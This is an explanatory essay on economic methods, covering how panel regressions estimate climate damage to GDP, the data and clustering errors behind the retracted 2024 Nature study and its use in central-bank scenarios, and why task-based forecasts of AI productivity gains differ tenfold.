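Newell and colleagues dropped the observations in the last row only because some of their models needed temperatures from earlier years, but dropping them alone more than doubled the projected damage. Burke and colleagues had already reported wide uncertainty, with about 30% of their statistical resamples showing a gain from warming.

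### Why a good fit cannot pick the winner

Newell and colleagues found that temperature explains very little of the variation in GDP growth. A linear temperature term explains 0.03% of the variation that remains after country and region-by-year effects, and a flexible curve explains 0.4%. Their best models' predictions of a country's growth in a given year are off by about 5 percentage points. A 23% loss of GDP by 2100 would require growth to be only about 0.3 percentage points lower per year, on average, over 90 years. A test that covers five years at a time has almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

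Newell and colleagues lean towards level effects but cannot rule out growth effects with 95% confidence. Level models were more often among the most accurate, and growth models with lags showed early losses reversing later. They also note that level models agree with the main integrated assessment models. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both kinds of model assume that losses do not compound. That assumption also explains much of the level models' narrow range.

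### Trends, lags and adaptation

Researchers add country trends because a country's growth may slow over decades for reasons unrelated to the weather while its temperature rises. Without the trends, a regression could attribute the slowdown to the heat. Emmerling and colleagues describe this risk as a key concern about the whole method, citing Kahn and colleagues. Burke and colleagues also preferred curved trends partly because they fitted the historical data better.

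Newell and colleagues reply that the trends fit noise in the historical data and then forecast badly. They are right about the forecasts, but a trend can forecast badly and still remove a bias from the temperature curve, so this does not settle which curve is correct. The projections to 2100 use only that curve from the regression and take their baseline growth from a separate scenario.

Dell and colleagues left country trends out of their main regressions and used separate year effects for each region and for poor countries. This protects against more kinds of coincidental correlation but removes much of the useful variation in temperature. Once these effects are removed, temperatures are more than 1°C from normal in under 2% of observations. Newell and colleagues warn that with so little variation, errors in the temperature records can distort the results more.

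The case for including lags is stronger. Nath and colleagues simulated economies in which heat lowered GDP for a single year, and regressions that left out past temperature and past growth wrongly showed an effect on growth. Newell and colleagues reran the regressions in which Burke and colleagues had included one to five lags, and could not distinguish the cumulative effect on growth from zero. However, each extra lag makes the estimate of that total less precise, so the true total could still differ from zero.

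Nath and colleagues also criticize the squared temperature term because it brings back differences between countries, which the country effects are supposed to remove. They tried an alternative term that lets the effect of an unusually hot year depend on how hot the country normally is. When they included both terms in one regression, the coefficient on squared temperature fell to almost zero.

Most projections assume people will adapt no better in future than they did in the past. Burke and colleagues defended this by comparing the first and second halves of their data, where they found no clear difference in the response to heat. Newell and colleagues repeated the comparison with their surviving models and got the same result. Dell and colleagues compared 1970–1985 with 1986–2000 and found that growth fell more in the poor countries that warmed more, by amounts similar to their yearly estimates.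 These results suggest adaptation has been slow so far. But land temperatures had risen by only about 1°C since 1970, so the results are limited evidence about how people would adapt to 3 or 4°C.

### An answer between level and growth

Nath and colleagues made one of the most careful attempts to reconcile the two camps. They argue that warming slows a country's growth for years or decades, but not forever, because countries learn from one another. In their model a country's technology Q depends on its own past technology and on that of the leading countries, Q*:

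Qₜ ∝ μₜ × (Qₜ₋₁)^(1−ω) × (Q*ₜ₋₁)^ω

The term μ measures how well the country adopts and invents technology, and in the model heat can lower it. If ω is 0, the country builds only on its own technology, and lasting heat slows its growth forever. If ω is 1, it builds only on the leaders' technology, and lasting heat causes a single drop in the level of its GDP. For values in between, the loss grows for a while and then settles at roughly 1/ω times the first year's loss.

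Their best estimate of ω is 0.08. By this equation, lasting harm that lowers output by 1% in the first year would eventually lower it by about 12%. Their data on temperature and GDP cannot exclude an ω of zero, so the case against permanent growth effects rests largely on other evidence. For example, differences in income between countries tend to last, while differences in growth rates tend to fade.

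Nath and colleagues also corrected for the tendency of hot years to follow hot years. In a country that averages 25°C, about 20% of an unexpected rise in temperature remains five years later. GDP is about 1.1% lower in the year of a 1°C shock and 1.7% lower five years on, but some of the later loss comes from the heat that remains. They therefore divided the total GDP loss over ten years by the total extra heat over the same years. They estimate that a permanent extra degree costs a hot country about 3 to 5% of GDP.

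They project that 3.7°C of warming would lower global GDP by 8 to 13% in 2099. The differences between methods are much larger for some regions. Their estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is a loss of 21%, compared with 5% if heat affects only the same year's output and 88% if it slows growth permanently. They call their projections for the hottest countries "tenuous", because those countries would reach temperatures that no country in the data has experienced.

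### Local and global temperature

The largest recent estimate comes from *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026). Bilal and Känzig argue that year effects remove most of the damage researchers want to measure. If a warmer planet brings more storms and droughts to many countries at once, the year effects absorb the harm those countries share.

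Bilal and Känzig therefore dropped the year effects and studied global average temperature, including the oceans. For each year, they predicted this temperature from temperatures at least two years earlier and treated the difference between the actual and predicted values as a shock. Typical shocks were 0.1 to 0.2°C and came from causes such as El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar cycles. They followed GDP for ten years after each shock.

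In data on 173 countries since 1960, a shock to global temperature, scaled up to 1°C, lowered GDP by 14% after six years, when the loss was largest (95% range: 6 to 22%). In data on 43 countries since 1860, the largest loss was 18%. Part of the warming from such a shock fades, so a permanent 1°C rise would do more harm, with an estimated long-run loss of over 20%. The same method applied to each country's own temperature gave a loss of only 3% for a permanent 1°C rise, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

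They think the difference comes mostly from extreme weather, which depends on ocean temperatures and moisture across the globe. In their data, very heavy rain and strong winds became more common after global temperature shocks but not after local ones. Changes in extreme heat, drought, rain and wind accounted for about half of their estimated GDP loss, but they don't break down the other half by cause.

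Without year effects, a recession or oil crisis that happened to follow a warm year could look like climate damage. The data since 1960 contain only 60 observations of global temperature, one per year, which makes such coincidences harder to rule out. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, oil prices and interest rates, and showed that no single year drives the result. They acknowledge that these controls matter for getting stable results from shorter periods since 1960. A 1°C shock is also five to ten times larger than the typical shocks they observed.

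Bilal and Känzig's headline estimate also changed during revision, from a loss of 12% per degree in a November 2024 draft to over 20%. Much of the increase probably comes from converting a temporary shock to a permanent one, because their social cost of carbon changed little, from $1,367 a tonne in the draft to a little over $1,200.

| Estimate | Warming assumed | Loss of world GDP around 2100 |
|---|---|---|
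| Newell and colleagues, level models | 4.3°C above pre-industrial | 1–3% |
| Nath and colleagues | 3.7°C | 8–13% |
| Burke and colleagues | 4.3°C above pre-industrial | 23% |
| Bilal and Känzig | 2°C above 2024 | 53% |

Bilal and Känzig, whose estimate is the highest in the table, assumed long-lasting effects on the level of GDP rather than a permanent effect on its growth, so settling the older argument about levels and growth would not bring their estimate into line with the others. Their estimate for local temperature, 3% per degree, is close to the 2.2 to 3.5% that Nath and colleagues found. The two teams now disagree mainly about whether a country's own temperature captures most of the harm from a warmer planet.

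Nobody has resolved the disagreement between local and global estimates. Local estimates probably miss some worldwide harm because their method removes it by design. But the global estimate rests on far fewer independent observations, and it implies that world GDP would already be more than 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. Emmerling and colleagues compared damage functions with errors in past IMF growth forecasts, and they doubt the most severe functions, at least over short periods.

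Banks and regulators have had to choose between these estimates despite the disagreement. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics uses the 2015 estimate by Burke and colleagues. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, switched from an older panel study to a 2024 one in *Nature*, which the journal has since retracted.

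## What went wrong in the retracted 2024 study of climate costs?

The retracted study, *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany and appeared in *Nature* in April 2024. It projected that warming would leave average incomes 19% lower by 2049 than they would otherwise have been, and about 62% lower by 2100 with high emissions. According to *This climate study made a big error*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald, these losses were about three times earlier estimates, and the US government and the World Bank used the study in financial planning.

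### From 1,600 regions to a 19% loss

Most earlier panel studies used one GDP figure per country per year. Kotz and colleagues used income data for more than 1,600 regions within countries, covering about 40 years. Besides average temperature, they included day-to-day temperature swings, total yearly rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. They estimated a loss of 13% from average temperature alone. The temperature swings added 4.9 percentage points, and the three rainfall variables together added 0.7.

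Their regression related a region's growth to changes in its climate over the current year and up to ten earlier years. For temperature alone, and leaving out the controls, it looked roughly like this:

growthₜ = α₀ΔTₜ + α₁ΔTₜ₋₁ + … + α₁₀ΔTₜ₋₁₀

ΔT is the change in temperature from one year to the next. If a region warms by 1°C and stays that warm, ΔT is 1 in the first year and 0 afterwards. Growth then changes by α₀ in the first year, α₁ in the second and so on. The total effect on income is the sum of all eleven coefficients. If each were −0.5 percentage points, income would end up about 5.5% lower. A regression with no lags and the same α₀ would give a loss of 0.5%.

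Kotz and colleagues found effects lasting 8 to 10 years for temperature and about 4 years for rainfall. They called this a "robust lower bound" on how long the harm lasts, because such a regression assumes no lasting effect on growth unless the lags show one. But noise or bad data in the later coefficients can make the total too large, so the method gives a lower bound only when those coefficients are right.

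They then combined the regressions with 21 climate models. The likely range for the loss in 2049 was 11 to 29%, where "likely" means roughly a two-in-three chance. The loss came to $38 trillion a year at 2005 prices, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

The "commitment" in the title came from a statistical test. Projected damages under very high and very low emissions were indistinguishable until 2049, so Kotz and colleagues concluded that the world was already committed to the losses before then. This has some physical basis, since today's emission choices change temperatures only slowly. But the date also depends on how precise the estimates are. Noisier data would push it later even if the damages themselves were no larger.

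One of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers found the method fairly convincing but had "a hard time in believing the results", which seemed too large for effects that were not fully permanent. The reviewer approved the paper after some exchanges with the authors.

### What happened without Uzbekistan

*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. The first, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025), reran the analysis leaving out a different country each time. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, and the loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%. Removing any other country barely changed the projections.

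The dataset showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. According to World Bank figures reported by the Daily Herald, the country's yearly growth was between −0.2% and 7.7%.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traced the collapse in 2000 to a currency conversion. The data for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports, and later data came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. Whoever prepared the earlier figures had converted them into local currency at the market exchange rate instead of the purchasing-power rate, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. That would make the earlier figures too high, so GDP seemed to crash when the source changed. PIK's explanation doesn't cover the jumps in 2010.

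An ordinary regression gives more influence to more unusual observations, whatever the size of the economy. That is how such a small country could matter so much, which Hsiang said was not intuitive. A 90% fall in GDP is a change of −2.3 in its logarithm. For the same change in temperature, it affects the result as much as about 77 observations in which growth was 3 points below normal.

The regression's ten lags probably made this worse, because it compared the false collapse in 2000 with temperature changes in that year and in each of the ten years before. One bad growth figure could therefore distort all eleven temperature coefficients, which the projection then added together.

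The 23% loss that remained for 2100 matches what Hsiang himself had found with Burke and Miguel in 2015, so the critique also supported his earlier work. That is only a weak reason to doubt the critique, because Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code and anyone could repeat the test. The match doesn't confirm the 23% either. Roger Pielke, a frequent critic of how researchers use extreme climate scenarios, noted in *Too Big to Fail* that after the critics' correction the projected losses were not statistically different from zero at any point in the century.

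### Why 20 regions may count as one or two

The second critique was about uncertainty, and would apply even if every GDP figure had been right. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, pointed out that dividing countries into an average of about 20 regions each greatly increases the number of observations but may add little information. A recession or a change of government tends to affect all of a country's regions at once.

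To allow for such links, economists use clustered standard errors, which measure uncertainty without assuming that observations in the same group are unrelated. Kotz and colleagues used them, but made each region its own group. Their calculation allowed for links between different years in Texas, for example, but not between Texas and Ohio in the same year.

Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK, checked this against the regression's residuals, the part of growth it doesn't explain. Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between different years in one region, which averaged only −0.03. They had not allowed for correlation between different regions of one country, which averaged 0.65 overall, 0.76 within the United States and 0.79 within China.

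A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a country has n regions, all with the same change in temperature in a given year, and their residuals have variance σ² and correlation ρ. If the residuals were independent, the variance of their sum would be nσ². With correlation it is

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, the bracket is 1 + 19 × 0.65, or about 13.4. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it should be about 3.7 times the figure calculated by treating the regions as independent. An estimate that seemed to be five standard errors from zero, which most economists would call overwhelming evidence, would be only 1.4 standard errors away. The 20 regions would provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

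This is the upper end of the correction for a country of that size. If regions of one country have different weather, they do provide some separate evidence about its effects. A standard approximation multiplies ρ by the correlation of the climate variable between regions:

| Correlation of the climate variable between regions | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
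| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 3.7 |

A hot year usually affects most of a small country, so the lower rows are often more accurate for average temperature. Local downpours vary more between regions, so the correction for them should be smaller.

When Schötz grouped the data by country and year, none of the coefficients for average temperature remained statistically significant, although that variable accounted for most of the projected loss. The correction also weakened the case for using so many lags. Kotz and colleagues had chosen the lags partly with statistical criteria that reward a close fit and penalize extra terms, but those criteria assume that the residuals are unrelated to one another. In Schötz's simplified correction, a regression with no climate variables scored best on these criteria.

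Schötz then kept the original regression and recalculated only the uncertainty of its projections. This moved the date at which high and low emissions lead to measurably different damage from 2049 to beyond 2100. The later date means only that these data cannot distinguish damage under the two paths before then. Nobody believes that the world is committed to a century of losses whatever it emits, as the paper's original reasoning would imply.

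Schötz concluded that the study did not provide the robust evidence that climate policy needs. A correct standard error can be so large that the data are compatible with both a 19% loss and no loss, so he did not show that warming is harmless.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, also objected to the lags. Its members have an interest in lower damage figures, because supervisors can use them to test banks. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, the group's argument, by Hopper, was that adding up the lagged effects without letting them fade probably exaggerated the damage, and that a model with fewer lags would be better. The first point is not decisive by itself, because adding up lags is normal practice. The second agrees with what Schötz found using the study's own data, and the banks' interest is no reason to dismiss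 it.

### From 19% to 17%, with a wider range

Kotz and colleagues posted a revised analysis in August 2025, when the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data for 1995–1999 and removed growth figures calculated by comparing GDP from two different sources. They also added a curved time trend to the controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart.

The estimated loss by mid-century fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%, while the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gave the new cost as $32 trillion a year, about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. The dollar total fell proportionally more than the percentage loss because the revised losses were more concentrated in poor regions. PIK said the core findings held.

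Hsiang disagreed, telling the Washington Post that redesigning an analysis to reach a preferred answer was "antithetical to the scientific method". The original method without Uzbekistan gives 6%, and the revised method with corrected Uzbek data gives 17%. Accurate data from one small country should hardly change the result, so most of the gap probably comes from the other changes. Removing growth figures that span two data sources is easy to defend, but the curved trend is harder to judge. Newell and colleagues showed with the 2015 study that a change in trends alone can turn a large loss into a gain. The authors chose the new controls after seeing how the critique changed their result, so 17% is weaker evidence than if they had chosen them in advance.

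PIK also reported that the revised estimate stays inside its main uncertainty range when Uzbekistan is left out. That is an easy test to pass, because the range is 6 to 31% and even a fall from 17% to 7% would stay inside it.

The new range does not rule out zero loss at the usual 95% standard either, because it covers only about two-thirds of the probability. If the errors followed a normal curve, the 95% range would run from a gain of about 8% to a loss of about 43%.

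Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his criticism, because belonging to the same economy can link regions that are far apart. In a reply that PIK (2025) sent to the same outlet, the authors said that the correlations fade with distance. They added that they had also shown results with a 1,000 km limit and with grouping by country.

Schötz's figures suggest that both sides could be describing the same data. For two regions of one country, the average correlation was 0.65 when they were less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 when further apart. For regions in different countries, it fell from 0.17 to −0.02. Distant pairs are more often in different countries, so the average over all pairs would fall with distance even though the correlation within countries did not. These figures come from the original regression, and the revised one may differ. Still, they favour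 Schötz, because a 500 km limit would leave out strong correlations across large countries such as the United States, China and Brazil.

*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute took full responsibility for the error and thanked all four critics by name. The authors planned to submit a new version for peer review but gave no date, and no journal appears to have published one by early December 2026.

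The EDHEC Climate Institute defended the wider field, and to some extent the paper. It argued that most journals would have asked only for a correction, and that the study had made advances by using regional data and more climate variables. The institute's own estimates, made from different data, agreed with those of Kotz and colleagues "in sign and order of magnitude". That agreement is useful evidence that warming does harm, but it can't settle whether 6% or 19% is closer to the truth, because those two figures also have the same sign and differ by only about a factor of three. The institute has a stake in the subject, because it produces its own regional damage projections to go with the central banks' scenarios.

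### The central banks' scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) adopted the study's damage function in November 2024, seven months after publication. Central banks and commercial banks use the network's scenarios to test how climate change might affect the financial system. The NGFS (2024) said in its overview of Phase V, the fifth edition of its scenarios, that the new function reflected the latest scientific evidence and significantly increased projected losses. Carbon Tracker, a climate and finance think tank, put those losses at 15% of GDP by 2050 and 30% by 2100, about three times the network's earlier figures. It also cited a review by Britain's budget watchdog in which the average published estimate for 4°C of warming was a loss of only 4.2%.

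The previous NGFS function came from a 2020 paper by Kalkuhl and Wenz, according to ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios*. Leonie Wenz also co-wrote the 2024 study, so the network had replaced one estimate with a much higher one from an overlapping team.

After the critiques appeared, the NGFS told users in a notice on its website that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was true of the authors' central estimate, but the notice left out the 6% figure from the first critique and the much wider uncertainty.

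On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when using Phase V. It said it had chosen the study because it covered a wider range of climate variables and took a middle course between temporary and permanent effects on growth. Those are reasons to prefer the study's design, but they are little evidence that its result would survive a check. The network added that its scenarios are not forecasts, and that the retraction did not affect its short-term scenarios or most results about the shift away from fossil fuels. It promised a new method by the end of 2026 and an independent scientific advisory committee.

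In the meantime, Lloyds, NatWest and HSBC had all used NGFS analysis based partly on the retracted paper, as they acknowledged according to IBTimes UK's *British Banks Criticised Over Use of Exaggerated Net Zero Study*. The article suggested that this might have influenced their lending. That is possible, but using a scenario in a risk assessment doesn't mean that a bank refused anyone a loan because of it.

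In its July 2026 strategy, *From Principles to Practice*, the NGFS again promised a better assessment of physical damage in the next edition of its scenarios, Phase VI, and left possible changes to the wider modelling framework for Phase VII. PIK remains one of the institutes preparing the new scenarios. In late October 2026, the network's list of recent publications did not yet include Phase VI, so the latest long-term scenarios listed were still the ones built on the retracted study.

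## How can one formula give AI productivity gains that differ tenfold?

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity over the next decade use a task-based model. It treats production as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or drawing blood, each of which people or machines can do. The forecaster estimates how much of this work AI will affect and how much cheaper AI will make it, then multiplies the two. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this method and estimated a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and estimated 6.8%.

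### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In Project Syndicate, Acemoglu summarised it as the share of tasks that AI automates times the average cost saving. More exactly, when technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper,

gain in TFP ≈ the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving on that task)

Suppose checking invoices makes up 2% of GDP and AI lowers its cost by 10%. The economy can then check the same invoices with fewer people and machines, freeing resources worth 0.2% of GDP.

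Cheaper checking would also lead firms to check more invoices and some clerks to move to other work. In a competitive economy, these shifts add almost nothing if the change is small. Employers had already put workers where they earned the most, so the last hour of work was worth about the same in every use, and moving a few hours between uses gains very little. Under the theorem, only the fall in cost matters, whether AI replaces the clerk or makes the clerk faster.

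Large savings complicate the formula because they also change the shares of GDP. How the shares change depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks are poor substitutes, a task that becomes much cheaper takes up less of total spending, and further savings on it matter less. But this explains little of the gap between forecasts, which comes mainly from the numbers forecasters put into the formula. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI does 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, the simple multiplication gives a TFP gain of 14.4% and their full model gives 13.4%.

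### Acemoglu's four inputs

In the published version of his paper, Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculated

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The 0.20 is the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rate 19,265 tasks from an official US list of what each occupation involves. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. He then weighted each occupation by its total wages.

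The 0.23 is the share of exposed tasks in which using AI would cost less than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated this share for computer vision, software that recognises images. Acemoglu had no other source, so he applied their figure to every kind of AI, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". Together, the first two inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy within ten years.

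The 0.27 is the saving in labour costs. It is the average of the results of two experiments, one in which people finished writing tasks 40% faster with AI and one in which customer service staff worked 14% faster. Wages are only part of what a task costs, so Acemoglu multiplied the 0.27 by labour's share of costs in the affected industries, 0.535. That makes the overall saving 14.4%.

An earlier draft gave 0.71%, which many later comparisons still use. The whole difference seems to come from that draft's labour share, because replacing 0.535 with 0.57 gives 0.71%.

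Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments tested tasks that AI can learn easily, where success is clear and follows from simple rules. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client is harder for it to learn. He classed about 73% of the exposed work as easy and assumed a labour saving of only 7% on the rest, half of what the customer service study found. These assumptions lower the total to 0.53%. Nobody had measured savings on the hard tasks, and he calls the assumptions speculative.

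He also expected adoption to be slow, noting that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. By late 2025, 18% of firms were using it, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Investing in AI is different from using it, but adoption seems to have moved faster than he expected.

His 0.66% is an upper bound only for AI that resembles the systems in those experiments and costs about as much. He left out new kinds of work and faster scientific progress because he thought large scientific advances were unlikely within ten years. He found that most changes to the inputs made little difference. Adding a third experiment, on programming, raised the estimate to 0.89%, and assuming AI's costs fall by 10% a year raised it to about 0.9%. Much larger estimates require larger changes, usually to several inputs at once.

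### How the gap reaches ten

Philippe Aghion works at the Collège de France, INSEAD and the London School of Economics, and Simon Bunel at the Banque de France. They chose new values for three of the four inputs. A comparison by the MIT Stone Center sets their numbers beside those in Acemoglu's published paper:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
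| Share of those tasks where AI pays for itself | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

None of these differences is outlandish, but they all move the estimate in the same direction, and their effects multiply. The first two account for most of the gap. Putting only those two into Acemoglu's calculation raises his estimate from 0.66% to 4.3%.

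The exposure estimates differ threefold because the studies define exposure differently. Aghion and Bunel took 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. Two studies that rated tasks had found 18.5% and 19.9%. Using the 60%, which is a share of tasks, as a share of GDP also assumes that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries.

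A broad definition of exposure also makes a large average saving less likely. If 60% of work counts as exposed, much of it must be work that AI helps with only a little. Aghion and Bunel nevertheless applied a 40% saving from experiments on tasks that suited AI well. Acemoglu's narrow definition fits the experiments better, but it excludes any gain from tasks where AI could do up to half of the activities.

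On profitability, Aghion and Bunel have the stronger case, because the 23% assumes that AI gets no cheaper for ten years. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as one study found, the share rises to about 50%. If they fall by 50% a year, it rises to about 80%. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips don't make a task equally cheaper, because firms also pay for data and programming. That may slow the fall in costs, but it hardly justifies assuming no fall at all. The 23% and the higher shares come from the same study of computer vision, so they don't directly show when a language model pays for itself.

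The gap in savings arises because Aghion and Bunel used the same three experiments differently from Acemoglu. They included the programming experiment, which found a gain of 56%, while Acemoglu left it out of his main estimate because the task was so narrow. For customer service, they used a gain of about 25%, measured after staff had used the tool for a few months, while Acemoglu used the 14% average. The last ratio, 1.07, arises because they copied the labour share from an early draft of Acemoglu's paper, and he later revised that figure.

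Aghion and Bunel give a range for each input, and together the ranges imply between 0.07 and 1.24 points of TFP growth a year. Their preferred figure of 0.68 points, which they call a median, comes from one combination of inputs they chose, with exposure near the top of its range and the saving at the very top. Acemoglu's inputs are almost all at the bottom of the same ranges, so the middle of the evidence Aghion and Bunel reviewed probably lies between the two published estimates.

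They support the larger number with historical comparisons. If AI matches what electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it matches what computers and the internet did for the United States, the rise would be 0.8 points. These comparisons don't depend on the four inputs, but they assume that AI's effect will be comparable to that of these earlier technologies, which is part of what the forecast is supposed to estimate.

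The MIT Stone Center turned the formula into an online tool that lets users adjust each input. Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's figures for the other three inputs gives a gain of 2.3% over ten years.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI system Claude. They say the views are their own, and they do not claim to know which scenario is likely. Their first-order formula has the same structure, but it uses the share of work actually done with AI instead of whether AI would pay for itself. It also measures the gain in logarithms, so 0.45 means that costs fall by about 36%.

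| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks AI can affect | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of that work done with AI | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain each time (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of income | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock in 2030, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
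| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total in about six years. The extreme scenario produces about twenty times as much, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Judging by how people use Claude at work, AI could affect about 14% of labour tasks, and people used AI for about 10% of that work. The 10% is lower than the share of firms with AI because most of those firms use it for only a few tasks. Multiplying the two percentages by a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 and by the labour share implies that AI had raised US TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4% by mid-2026.

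In mid-2026, AI did about 1.4% of the country's labour tasks. By the start of 2030, it does 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years, as well as a much larger gain on each task. The 2030 values are assumptions rather than forecasts, although Korinek and colleagues chose the values in the first row to span the range of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible.

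Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports that economists who reviewed a draft also disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In these scenarios GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, because the amount of capital grows as well. For small changes,

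gain in GDP ≈ gain in TFP + capital's share of income × growth in the capital stock

In the modest scenario, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.40 × 2.3, or 1.6%. It gives 8.6% and 36% for the other two scenarios. The model's figures for those two are lower, at 8.3% and 32.4%, because the formula is only approximate for large changes and ignores a rise in unemployment, which reaches 11.9% in the extreme scenario.

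Capital grows because a more productive economy offers better returns, which attracts investment, and because automation requires new machines to do tasks that people used to do. Acemoglu's simplest calculation includes only the first effect. He assumes that capital grows in line with output, which turns his 0.66% gain in TFP into a 1.16% gain in GDP. When he assumes that firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the GDP gain rises to between 1.4% and 1.56%.

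The step from TFP to GDP adds an uncertainty of its own. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1% rise in the rental price of capital brings forth 3% more of it. They set this higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, because data centres can raise money worldwide and take only a year or two to build. The choice matters a great deal:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
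|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 3% (their assumption) | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% |

The forecast for the extreme scenario can therefore double without any change in what AI can do or how much people use it.

A larger GDP gain doesn't always mean a larger gain in living standards, either. Acemoglu notes that households fund extra investment by consuming less than they otherwise could. If a country builds many data centres, its GDP will rise by more than its households' consumption does.

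### Asking Claude how much time it saves

Anthropic has also tried to measure the savings directly. Its *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) analysed 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. Claude read each one and estimated how long the work would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude's help. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the estimated time saving was about 80%.

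The company then applied Hulten's theorem. It weighted each task by the time workers in that occupation spend on it and by the occupation's share of US wages, and assumed no gain for tasks outside the sample. If the whole economy adopted these systems over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 points a year and TFP growth by about 1.1.

This is far above Acemoglu's estimate mainly because the saving on each task is much larger. Expressed as a logarithm, an 80% time saving is 1.6, about six times his 27%. Using logarithms rather than plain fractions also matters, because the logarithm is twice the fraction for an 80% saving but nearly the same (0.31) for a 27% saving. An 80% saving is also larger than the small changes for which Hulten's theorem holds.

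The 80% figure is probably too high. The estimates leave out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. People also bring Claude the jobs it does well, and the calculation assumes that it would save as much time on every other instance of the same task. Anthropic had Claude estimate the length of 1,000 software jobs with known completion times. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is evidence that Claude can rank jobs by length, but little evidence that the average saving is right, because the test did not measure how much time Claude saved.

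Other choices make the estimate too low. It assumes that AI won't improve for ten years and leaves out any gains from tasks that people had not yet tried with Claude.

Anthropic (2026) revised its estimate in its January 2026 Economic Index report, using conversations from November 2025 and this time allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reported that this lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), the 1.2 comes from conversations on Claude.ai and the 1.0 from companies that connect Claude to their own software, where the tasks are harder. The success rate on those automated tasks falls to 50% at about 3.5 hours of work, compared with about 19 hours on Claude.ai, where users can correct mistakes as they go.

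Allowing for failure therefore removes between a third and nearly half of the gain. The estimate falls further when Anthropic allows for bottlenecks, which are essential parts of a job that AI can't speed up.

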